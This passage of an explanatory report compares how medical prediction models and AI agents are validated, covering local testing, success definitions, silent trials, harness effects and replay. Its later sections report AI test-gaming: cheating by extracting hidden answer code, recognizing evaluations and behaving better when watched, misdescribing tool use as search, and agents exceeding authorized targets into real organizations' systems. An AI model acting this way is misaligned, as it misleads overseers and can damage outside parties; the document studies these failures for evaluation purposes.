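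Bottlenecks are a plausible explanation, though release counts may understate the gain. A team that releases monthly may keep to that schedule and put more into each version. The release figures also cover only the minority of developers in the sample who had published a release shortly before adopting AI.

The 180% rise in commits overstates the growth in total activity because it is an average of each developer's percentage change, and the least active developers had the largest percentage gains. A developer who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much in this average as one who goes from 100 to 200.

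The researchers also checked whether people were using more finished software, based on data from four app marketplaces. New apps became more common in most of the marketplaces from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. As with Booking.com's offline gains, improving an intermediate measure did not guarantee an improvement in the final one. The new apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet. The marketplaces also exclude software that companies build for their own use, where agents could be more valuable.

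### Research questions without an answer key

An agent given a bug report has a fairly clear goal. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a much vaguer task. They asked agents to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect dataset shift in models for tabular data.

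Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing power for experiments. The agents searched the literature, fixed broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People helped with a few practical matters, such as a bug in the harness, and asked for a more readable draft.

The original papers' authors then graded the results and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. In the study of dataset shift, the agent tried a few ways of using a model's internal workings to detect a shift. When these failed, it concluded that no such method would work. An AI reviewer had raised much the same objection, but the agent responded to criticism mainly by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget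 unspent.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Conference reviewing is also inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that NeurIPS would reject about half of the papers it accepts if it repeated the process. The study had no human baseline like METR's 47 changes to show how strictly these graders would judge a person's work. Even so, the scores were far below the threshold for acceptance, and the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended accepting either paper.

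Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents can do research, but they show that an agent can complete nearly all the engineering in a project and still fail to answer the research question.

### What newer models have changed

Models improved on both of METR's standards. Claude Opus 4 failed the tests less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the additional passing changes had poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality. METR found weak evidence that acceptance by maintainers was rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer significant when METR counted only the leading model at each date. Because models have improved, the study's rejection rates are a poor estimate for current agents.

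Field data suggest that later models helped further, but growing use of AI can be mistaken for the effect of a new model. Among early users of Claude Code, a coding agent, Demirer and colleagues found that the gain in commits rose sharply after Claude Opus 4.5 came out in late 2025. When He and colleagues tested a made-up release date in August 2025, they found as large an effect as for the real releases, because developers were using AI more every month.

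Engineering obstacles have become less of a problem. Before the research experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix, and they were wrong. The failures of judgment were more persistent, and nearly all of them recurred when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness. The researchers plan to test newer models, so it is too early to treat these failures as a lasting limit.

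A better model cannot remove the part of the gap that comes from how performance is measured. Automated tests that ignore documentation give the same score to a documented change and an undocumented one, and a count of merged pull requests is the same whether or not anyone read them carefully. Researchers could measure how much of the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments remains by repeating METR's blinded review with current models and letting each agent revise its work once after a maintainer's comments.

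## Validation and workflow lessons that carry over to agents

Most of the gaps in the earlier cases had one or more of six causes, and agents have already run into several of them.

| Cause | Clearest example | Also seen in |
|---|---|---|
| Site differences | Covid-19 networks that recognized where a scan came from | Epic Sepsis Model, Mayo ECG software |
| Outcome definition | Code that passed automated tests but that maintainers rejected | Epic Sepsis Model, Booking.com |
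| Unusable inputs | Photographs that Google's software rejected in Thai clinics | Toronto kidney model, chatbot users in Britain |
| Information users already had | Sepsis alerts that came after doctors had ordered treatment | First-generation mammography software |
| Unit of scoring | Epic's version 2, scored per hospital stay or per prediction | Commits and releases on GitHub |
| Capacity to act | Pull requests that no person reviewed | Thai eye specialists, clinicians in Nairobi |

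Each cause suggests a check an organization can run before it relies on a system. The medical evidence for these checks is mostly stronger than the evidence from agents, which researchers have studied for only a few years.

### Testing on the site's own cases

A prediction model's performance at one hospital is a poor guide to its performance at the next. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons: patients differ between places, staff measure and record things differently, and both change over time. In one example, researchers tested a Covid-19 mortality model on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its average AUROC was 0.77, but a new hospital could expect anything from 0.63 to 0.87. Calibration varied even more. The model might predict four times as many deaths as occurred at one new hospital, and only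 about half as many at another.

Van Calster and colleagues therefore recommend a local test before a hospital uses a model. They cite a rule of thumb that such tests need at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome group. If 4% of a hospital's patients develop sepsis, it would need records from at least 2,500 patients.

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) go further, proposing that each site test a model before using it and retest it regularly, instead of relying on external validation. Many models use inputs that reflect how a hospital is run, so we should not expect them to work equally well everywhere. Youssef and colleagues say that if a model predicted readmissions equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible.

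In their letter, Youssef and colleagues make a good case for local tests but a weaker one for dropping external ones. A hospital deciding whether to buy a model has no results of its own yet, but it can use a range from external tests, such as 0.63 to 0.87, to judge how much risk it is taking. They also say local validation can measure a model's usefulness. A silent test cannot do that, because nobody acts on the output.

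Some evidence suggests that agents' results also depend on the site. At the software company that doubled its output, developers gained much more from AI in new repositories than in older ones. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, found that public tests rarely fit the work agents do. They interviewed the teams behind 20 agents and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Their main results cover 86 systems in pilot or regular use.

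Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark (a set of tasks with known answers) and relied on user feedback, monitoring and live comparisons between versions. The other five built their own, mostly from existing material such as logs and support tickets. A benchmark made for one client may not suit another, because each has its own tools and requirements. In regulated fields, collecting and labeling the cases could take months.

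This shows why teams need local test cases, but not how much those cases improve an agent. Pan and colleagues studied only agents that had reached users, and they did not compare the results of teams with and without benchmarks.

### Fixing the definition of success first

The measured accuracy of version 2 of Epic's sepsis model depended on how sepsis was defined. How success is defined matters at least as much for agents, which can finish a task and give the right answer but still have done the work wrongly.

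*ClinLens* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured all three by giving agents 126 data-analysis tasks on archived hospital records. In a typical task, the agent must find the right hospital stay for a patient, gather the notes, X-rays and heart recordings from the right period, run a statistical analysis, and submit an answer with the supporting tables. A strict check tests whether the answer is correct and the supporting work is valid. The table compares two OpenAI models in the same harness, Codex.

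| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Finished and submitted a result | 86.4% | 100% |
| Gave the correct final answer | 54.0% | 15.0% |
| Passed the strict check | 29.4% | 5.5% |

Sol was the best agent in the study, but anyone who counted only finished runs would have picked Luna.

The agents sometimes got the right answer from the wrong records. In ten other combinations of model and harness, 194 of 1,260 runs gave the correct answer, but only 83 of those passed the strict check. Half of the other 111 first failed because the agent had not linked the evidence to the right hospital stay or examination, which was also the most common failure overall. In the 1,010 runs where Zhu and colleagues could trace the steps, the agent used the right patient's records in 899, but linked them to the right stay or examination in only 59 of those.

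These rates probably understate how well agents do on ordinary work, because Zhu and colleagues favored tasks that had proved difficult. The strict check also compares each run with one fixed way of doing the analysis, so it may fail some runs that an expert would accept. It is useful when a hospital plans to reuse the tables and needs them to be right. A hospital that needs only a single number might accept a correct answer without the check, but an agent that used the wrong records to get it may get the next answer wrong.

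An organization should choose its definition before it sees any results. Otherwise it can report 86%, 54% or 29% for the same agent, and its staff will be tempted to choose the highest.

### Errors that reach people, and the errors staff already make

A team also has to decide what to count. Epic's version 2 looked much less accurate when researchers counted predictions instead of hospital stays. Agent developers can count steps, tasks or customers.

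Suppose an agent handles an insurance claim in five steps and gets each step right 98% of the time. If errors are independent and any one of them spoils the decision, the share of correct decisions is

0.98⁵ = 0.904

An error rate of 2% per step becomes almost 10% per claim. A customer who makes four claims a year has about a one-in-three chance of getting at least one wrong decision. Errors are better measured per claim or per customer than per step, because developers see the steps but wrong decisions harm the customer. In the coding studies, commits rose far more than releases, which supports this lesson for agents.

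The resulting error rate means little until someone compares it with what staff achieve without the system. Many of Epic's sepsis alerts, for example, flagged problems that doctors had already acted on. A comparison can also make the software look better, since METR's maintainers rejected many human-written changes too.

Only 39% of the teams in Pan and colleagues' survey had compared their agent with existing software or with people doing the work. Another 26% said there was no meaningful baseline. In one case, a human resources agent replaced a mixture of people and software, which made a technical comparison difficult. But a company can still compare the whole process before and after it introduces an agent, including how long a request takes and how often someone has to correct the result.

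Among survey respondents who had evaluated alternatives, 83% preferred the agent. That is weak evidence that agents do better, because the survey covers people who had already chosen to deploy one.

### A silent trial of an agent that drafts claim decisions

Mistakes in office work can take a long time to surface. Pan and colleagues describe an agent that helps clinicians get approval from insurers. Its developers get feedback only through delayed consequences, such as financial losses or patients waiting for approval. Developers can find errors sooner by running a silent trial.

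Suppose a health insurer wants an agent to draft decisions to pay or deny claims. It could run the trial as follows:

1. The insurer fixes the model, instructions and tools, and writes down what counts as a correct decision.
2. The agent receives each new claim at the same time as staff do. It can read records but cannot pay a claim or contact a customer.
3. The agent drafts a decision, or declines if documents are missing or unreadable. A second model rates its confidence in each draft from 0 to 100.
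4. Staff decide the claim as usual, without seeing the draft.
5. Senior reviewers check every case without knowing which decision came from the agent, and correct the staff's decision if necessary.
6. The insurer compares the drafts with the reviewed decisions, chooses a threshold for referral and tests it on later claims.

The second step prevents a kind of leakage. If the agent worked on old files, it might find a letter or payment that revealed the staff's decision.

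The insurer runs the trial on 2,000 recent claims and gets these invented but plausible results:

| Confidence in the draft | Claims | Wrong drafts | Wrong staff decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 1,000 | 10 | 12 |
| 80–89 | 500 | 20 | 13 |
| 60–79 | 250 | 30 | 13 |
| Below 60 | 150 | 45 | 14 |
| No draft | 100 | – | 8 |
| Total | 2,000 | 105 | 60 |

The agent is wrong on 5.5% of the 1,900 claims for which it wrote a draft, and staff are wrong on 2.7% of the same claims. Replacing staff on all of these claims would roughly double the errors. But on the 1,000 claims where the agent is most confident, it does about as well as staff.

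The insurer can accept the drafts with the highest confidence and refer the rest to staff. Suppose staff take 12 minutes to decide a claim, make the same errors as before on the claims referred to them, and later audit a random 10% of the accepted drafts.

| Rule | Claims referred | Wrong decisions | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff decide every claim | 2,000 | 60 | 400 |
| Refer drafts below 90 | 1,000 | 58 | 220 |
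| Refer drafts below 80 | 500 | 65 | 130 |
| Refer drafts below 60 | 250 | 82 | 85 |
| Refer only claims with no draft | 100 | 113 | 58 |

All the referral rules include the 100 claims with no draft. Leaving those claims out would make the agent look better, just as leaving out ungradable photographs made the eye-screening software look better.

The best threshold depends on how much a wrong decision costs. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Workflow-Aware Benchmarking for Healthcare NLP Agents*, propose scoring an agent's referrals with separate costs for missed and unnecessary ones, and want organizations to declare those costs before the test. They have not yet published results from this method. A simple version for the insurer is

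total cost = staff hours + (cost of a wrong decision in hours × number of wrong decisions)

If each wrong decision counts as 10 hours of work, a threshold of 80 is best. The total is then 780 hours, compared with 800 for a threshold of 90 and 1,000 for staff alone. If each wrong decision counts as more than about 13 hours, a threshold of 90 is better.

The average cost of errors doesn't show who bears them. An insurer loses money when it wrongly pays a claim, while a patient whose claim is wrongly denied may face a large bill or go without treatment. The insurer could set a higher threshold for denials, or have a person make every decision to deny a claim.

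The workload figures are probably too low. Referred claims tend to be difficult, so they should take longer than average. If the 500 claims referred at a threshold of 80 take 18 minutes each and the others take 10, staff need 175 hours with the agent instead of 130. The total without the agent is still 400 hours. The insurer also needs spare staff for bad months. If a hospital changes its forms and the agent declines 200 more claims, staff could have up to 40 extra hours of work.

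The error counts are uncertain too. The agent was wrong on 30 of the 1,500 claims with confidence of 80 or more, or 2%, but the true rate could be between about 1.4% and 2.8%. The difference between 58 and 65 wrong decisions could easily be due to chance. The insurer also chose its threshold using these same claims, which tends to make the chosen rule look slightly better than it is, so the last step tests the rule on later claims.

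Several parts of this procedure are already in use. Pan and colleagues found that some teams sent low-confidence outputs to experts and also checked a random sample of high-confidence ones. Other teams gave their agents read-only access. In 68% of the surveyed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, so most designs already include staff time. These reports do not show how many errors each practice prevents.

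There is little direct evidence on silent trials of agents. Penda's silent use of AI Consult in Nairobi comes close, but that tool only commented on notes and carried out no tasks.

### Testing again after a change

A model can become inaccurate without anyone changing it. Van Calster and colleagues cite EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, as one example. Researchers checked it on 317,292 operations performed in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the model predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, but only 2.8% died. The AUROC showed no steady decline, so a hospital that monitored only that measure would have missed the problem.

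Agents also change when a supplier releases a new model. Pan and colleagues report that a newer model can break an agent's workflow because developers have fitted the instructions and tests to the old model's behavior. For this reason, one team kept older models running alongside the new ones. In ClinLens, two models in the same harness had very different scores, which also suggests that a new model needs a new test.

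The insurer in the example could keep its 2,000 reviewed claims and rerun the agent on them after any change to the model, instructions or tools. Because both versions would process the same claims, a small difference in errors would be easier to detect. The insurer would need to add new claims as changes to policies and forms made the stored ones outdated.

Random audits can catch unannounced changes, but they work slowly. At a threshold of 80, staff would audit 150 of every 2,000 claims. They would find about three errors if the error rate stayed at 2% and about six if it doubled. But even at a 2% error rate, they would find six or more about 8% of the time, so one batch with six errors would not be convincing evidence of a problem.

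### What hospitals and agent developers do now

Many American hospitals that use predictive models have not tested them on their own patients. Nong and colleagues (2025) analyzed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals, and the University of Minnesota reports that about 65% of them used such models. Healthcare Dive reports that 61% of those users had checked accuracy on data from their own health system and 44% had checked for bias. (*Moving beyond the benchmarks* mistakenly describes all 2,425 hospitals as users of predictive models.) The percentages are self-reported and do not show how thorough the tests were.

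Hospitals with more money, and those that built their own models, were more likely to test the models they used. But purchased models have more need of testing, because they are more likely to have been trained on data from other hospitals' patients. About 79% of the hospitals with models had at least one from the company that supplied their record system, according to MedTech Dive.

Hospitals were also less likely to evaluate models for billing and outpatient follow-up than those for clinical care. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* suggests that hospitals may wrongly see administrative uses as less risky. An agent that handles insurance claims could easily get just as little evaluation, although a wrong denial can delay a patient's care.

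Agent developers mostly rely on people to check the work. Of the 31 people who answered the question about this in Pan and colleagues' survey, 74% used human review and 52% used another language model as a judge, often alongside human review. The percentages are rough because the sample is small. Human review can work well, but at the software company it did not keep up with the growing number of pull requests.

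American health organizations have begun to write these practices into guidance. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, issued a first document in September 2025, according to Katten's *New Joint Commission Guidance On The Use Of Artificial Intelligence In Healthcare*. They advise hospitals to ask vendors how they validated a product and whether they can validate it locally, as Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI* reports. They also recommend naming the people responsible for monitoring each tool and matching the amount of monitoring to the risk. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary in the medical journal *JAMA*, lists testing on local data and confidential reporting of safety problems to independent bodies among the recommendations.

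In June 2026, the Joint Commission (2026) launched a voluntary certification for hospitals that use AI, covering governance, data management, bias, monitoring and validation, and staff training. Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey announced in July that it was the first health system to earn it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hackensack Meridian 1st system to earn Joint Commission AI certification*. The certification applies to the organization and does not validate individual products, so a certified hospital still has to check whether each tool works on its patients.

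The American College of Radiology plans a separate program to evaluate how radiology departments govern, deploy and monitor AI, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*). Both programs are too new to show whether accredited hospitals catch more failures than others.

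## Where agents differ from fixed-task models

A sepsis model always does the same task, scoring patient records, and researchers can check each score against what happened to the patient. An agent might answer a billing question, correct a spreadsheet and cancel an order in the same hour, with a different standard of success for each. This breadth makes agents harder to test than the hospital models. Agents are also harder to test because they can take actions, recognize a test and exploit its scoring. Other differences favor agents, which may adapt to a new site without retraining.

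### How many trials a broad agent needs

Suppose an agent completes 300 independent trials of one kind of task without failing. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The trials rule out a failure rate much above 1%, but not one of 0.5%. If the agent does 20 different kinds of task, a company needs about 300 trials of each kind, or 6,000 in total, to establish the same limit for each. To be 95% confident that all 20 limits hold at once, it needs about 600 trials of each kind, or 12,000 in total.

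A smaller test would draw 300 tasks at random from the agent's actual work. If the agent fails none of them, the upper limit on its overall failure rate is about 1%. But if the 20 kinds are equally common, the sample contains only about 15 of each, and an agent with no failures in 15 trials could still fail 18% of the time on that kind. This may not matter if all failures do about the same harm, but it matters a great deal if the agent both answers questions about opening hours and deletes customers' accounts.

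A company can also concentrate its trials on the dangerous tasks. If it runs 300 trials for each of the five riskiest kinds of task and 60 for each of the other 15, it needs 2,400 trials. If there are no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1% for each of the riskiest kinds and about 5% for each of the others.

Each kind of task also needs its own outcome label. Experts may disagree about what counts as success, as the software maintainers did when they rejected many human-written changes. If reviewers wrongly reject 2% of good results, even a perfect agent will appear to fail about six times in 300 trials. Running more trials will not lower that error rate, but reviewing each apparent failure a second time might.

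An agent's accuracy can vary between kinds of task, and fixed-task models have a milder form of this problem. The accuracy of Epic's sepsis model, for example, varied between groups of patients. But a hospital could measure that variation by dividing one set of labeled records into groups, whereas a company testing an agent may have to build a new test for each kind of task.

Results transfer between tasks when the failures have a common cause. Trials with invoices will reveal that an agent misreads dates, a fault that also affects appointments, but they will probably not reveal that it misunderstands the refund policy. *AIPatient Arena* (2026) gives some evidence of transfer between similar tasks. It tested language models in simulated medical consultations and then ran 11 of them on three outside datasets. The ranking of the models stayed largely the same, although on one dataset most models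 had a different pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

A stable ranking helps in choosing a model, but it does not show that failure rates transfer. Two models that fail 1% and 2% of the time on one task could fail 10% and 20% of the time on another and still rank in the same order.

### The harness changes the score

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness. The benchmark consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal themselves. The score depends on how few actions a system needs compared with people.

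ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and requires the model to select which notes to carry forward as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
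|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The best Provider Adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% with the official harness to 38.3% after engineers changed two settings. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. OpenAI has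 an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra confirm that such settings can have a very large effect.

Comparing scores from different harnesses exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, still a large improvement.

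The surrounding software can matter just as much for a fixed-task model, as the change of image format did in Toronto, but that change was a fault that engineers could find and correct. Both ARC-AGI-3 harnesses work as intended. The Standard harness gives a fairer comparison between companies' models, while the Provider Adapter is closer to what OpenAI's customers use. A company that builds its own harness cannot rely on either score and has to test its model and harness together.

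### Old records and new actions

A hospital can test a new sepsis model on last year's patients because the model's scores cannot change last year's blood tests. An agent is harder to test on past records because its actions affect what it sees next. If the agent would have emailed a customer a different question than the employee did, the file does not contain the customer's answer to it. If an agent matches the employee's choice 90% of the time at each step, it will match an entire ten-step record in only about 35% of runs. In the rest, the record does not show what would have happened after the agent chose differently.

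Live sepsis alerts also changed later data, but researchers could avoid this by hiding the alerts from clinicians in a silent trial. Researchers learn less from a silent trial of an agent, because its actions aren't carried out and much of its value lies in how it responds to their results.

Replay can still show what an agent would do next. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's reply and had a new model write a replacement. They measured how often the new replies contained any of 20 kinds of misbehavior, and compared these forecasts with the rates after release. The rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 comparisons, and replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them. Forecasts from OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts were correct in seven.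 OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the replay forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5.

A much simpler method than replay is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate than this method for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, and it was no better on the overall measure the researchers had chosen in advance (p = 0.66). Replay was more useful when behavior changed substantially. In one case, the model sometimes used a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the live service, which engineers may be able to remove.

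Replay also misses rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

These ChatGPT tests covered a single reply. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate the agent's tool responses. They then asked a third model to pick the real run from pairs containing one real and one simulated run. At first, it chose the simulated run only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had access to the original run, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

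This is good evidence that simulated runs can look real, but a tool response that looks realistic may still be wrong. More encouragingly, simulated runs of GPT-5.4 had about the same rates of misbehavior as its real runs. But the simulations had the original run as a guide, which helps less when a new agent takes a very different path.

### Recognizing a test

Language models can often tell that they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could distinguish tests from real use in 746 transcripts. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones.

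Standard tests can be even easier to identify. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labeled 99% to 100% of standard test transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Many of the clues in the standard tests were obvious, such as exam-style questions. Using real work as test material therefore largely prevents chatbots from recognizing tests.

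A model that recognizes a test does not necessarily behave differently in it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of whether 25 models obeyed requests at different rates depending on whether they believed their answers were being observed. The difference was above 1% for only five of the models. The paper also cites research in which models' explicit mentions of being tested had little effect on their behavior.

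Other experiments have found larger effects. *Value Leakage* (2026) added a sentence to each prompt telling the model it was in a test, and this greatly reduced the measured bias of almost every model tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress signs of evaluation awareness. In some cases the model then became more likely to misbehave.

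These results are compatible because the experiments measured different behaviors and because a direct statement is a stronger cue than a suspicious prompt. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* also cites evidence that models are more sensitive to safety tests than to tests of ability. A company should therefore trust a good result for honesty or restraint less than a good result for fixing bugs.

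Developers can look for evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that Beam mentioned being tested about as often in most safety tests as on real prompts. The exception was a test that used jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model break its rules. The report warns that a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. Some suspicion may also be unavoidable. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that some risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably don't yet give to models, so the task itself can reveal the test.

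Researchers exposed the Covid-19 networks' shortcuts by testing them on scans from other sources. New test questions may not expose an agent that behaves better whenever it recognizes a test, because the agent may recognize them as a test too.

### Cheating and leaked answers

An agent can also raise its score by exploiting faults in the test. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer.

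METR's estimate of the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

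Estimates of an agent's success rate can differ widely because testers count cheating differently. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks, solves three properly, cheats on five and fails the other two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the tester discards those attempts and 80% if cheating counts as success.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for a company that needs the work done properly. But this can understate what a model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

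Cheating resembles the shortcuts that imaging models learned, but it can be easier to find because an agent leaves a record of its steps. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's written reasoning. Williams and colleagues warn that this advantage could disappear if future models skip steps in their reasoning or learn to hide their intentions.

A model can also score well because it has seen the answers before. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems that experts selected from SWE-bench. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original solution or exact details of the description for some problems. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, but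 did not estimate how much this raised their scores.

OpenAI's audit found faults in the tests as well. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that were not needed to fix the problem. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the problem description did not mention. OpenAI had chosen difficult problems, so the flaw rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. The 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the full set.

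Flawed tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, so an uncorrected score could be too high or too low. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement benchmark. The best models' pass rate on its public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited that benchmark too.

The developer of an imaging model can check its training scans for overlap with the test set, but a company that buys access to a language model usually cannot check what was in the training text. This makes local validation with recent private records even more valuable for agents, because those records are unlikely to be in the training text.

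### When a test can cause harm

A sepsis score in a silent trial cannot affect a patient, but an agent needs tools to carry out its tasks, and those tools may give it access to systems outside the test. In 2026, agents under test reached the systems of real organizations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI later built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model would go beyond its authorized target when a task was difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its products, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. That is a large improvement, but Astra may have recognized the test, and the strength of the result also depends on the number of trials. If there were no violations in 30 trials, the true rate could still be almost 10%, while none in 3,000 would limit it to about 0.1%.

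Williams and colleagues point out that giving an unreleased agent access to live systems makes a test realistic, but the agent could then leak information or cause damage, which are the harms the test is supposed to predict. Simulated tools and read-only access are safer, they note, but leave some uncertainty about what the agent would do with full access.

Medical trials can also cause harm, as the Saudi sepsis alerts may have, but a doctor or nurse had to act on each alert. An agent that only drafts insurance decisions has the same protection, so the danger depends largely on what the agent is allowed to do. A company can start with few permissions and add more as evidence accumulates, but it will need new trials for each important action it allows.

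### Moving to a new site

Many fixed-task models learned from the records of only a few hospitals. Language models learn from text by a great many authors, so they may depend less on any one site's practices. Most of the evidence comes from models that read medical records and return an answer, which is only one part of what an agent does.

*Improving drug identification in overdose death surveillance* compares several models at finding drugs in records of overdose deaths. BioClinicalBERT is a small language model trained on medical text and then adapted to this one task. The other two are versions of general models made for coroners' records. The paper measures performance by F1, which combines sensitivity and PPV and has a maximum of 1.

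| Model | F1 on the original data | F1 on outside data |
|---|---|---|
| BioClinicalBERT | 0.998 | 0.966 |
| Qwen-3, with three worked examples | 0.984 | 0.968 |
| Llama 3.2, without examples | 0.994 | 0.959 |

Compared with BioClinicalBERT, Qwen-3 lost half as much performance and Llama 3.2 lost slightly more, so general training did not guarantee a smaller drop. All three did well on the outside data, but an ordinary BERT model without the medical training scored only 0.723.

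Small task-specific models can lose much more accuracy at a new site. In *Application of the Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers Model*, a BERT model that coded injuries fell from 90% accuracy on its original test set to 71% at a second hospital. The second test had only 244 patients for 83 codes, and no general language model was tested on the same records.

Other language models have kept much of their performance at new sites. *A multimodal large language model for evidence-based autism spectrum disorder screening* (2026) tested a model on six datasets from sites not used in its training. The model's AUROC ranged from 0.93 to 0.99, but at one site about three in ten of the children it flagged did not have autism. The test compared autistic children with typically developing ones, which is probably easier than screening children with various other conditions.

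*Neural Signals Generate Clinical Notes in the Wild* (2026) describes a model that writes reports from recordings of brain activity. A version trained at another site scored 0.36 for word overlap with the local doctors' reports, compared with 0.56 for a version trained locally. The gap was much smaller for similarity in meaning, at 0.80 compared with 0.87. The outside model's reports kept much of the content but not the site's way of writing reports.

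Training on local data can still give better results. At two hospitals, language models classified brain scan reports accurately, but all except one appeared to do worse than smaller models adapted to hospital text (*Impact of hospital-specific domain adaptation on BERT-based models to classify neuroradiology reports*). *ClinicRealm* found that language models with no training on a hospital's records generally predicted deaths and readmissions less well than conventional models trained on the full set, but compared well with conventional models trained on only ten cases. Broad training may therefore help most at a small clinic or a new service with few records.

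The benefits of specialized training can also carry over to other sites. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, extra training on diagnosis raised language models' accuracy at an outside institution by 16 to 19 percentage points. None of these studies compares a complete agent with a fixed-task model on the same work at several sites, so any advantage for agents remains unproven.

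### Written instructions and requests for information

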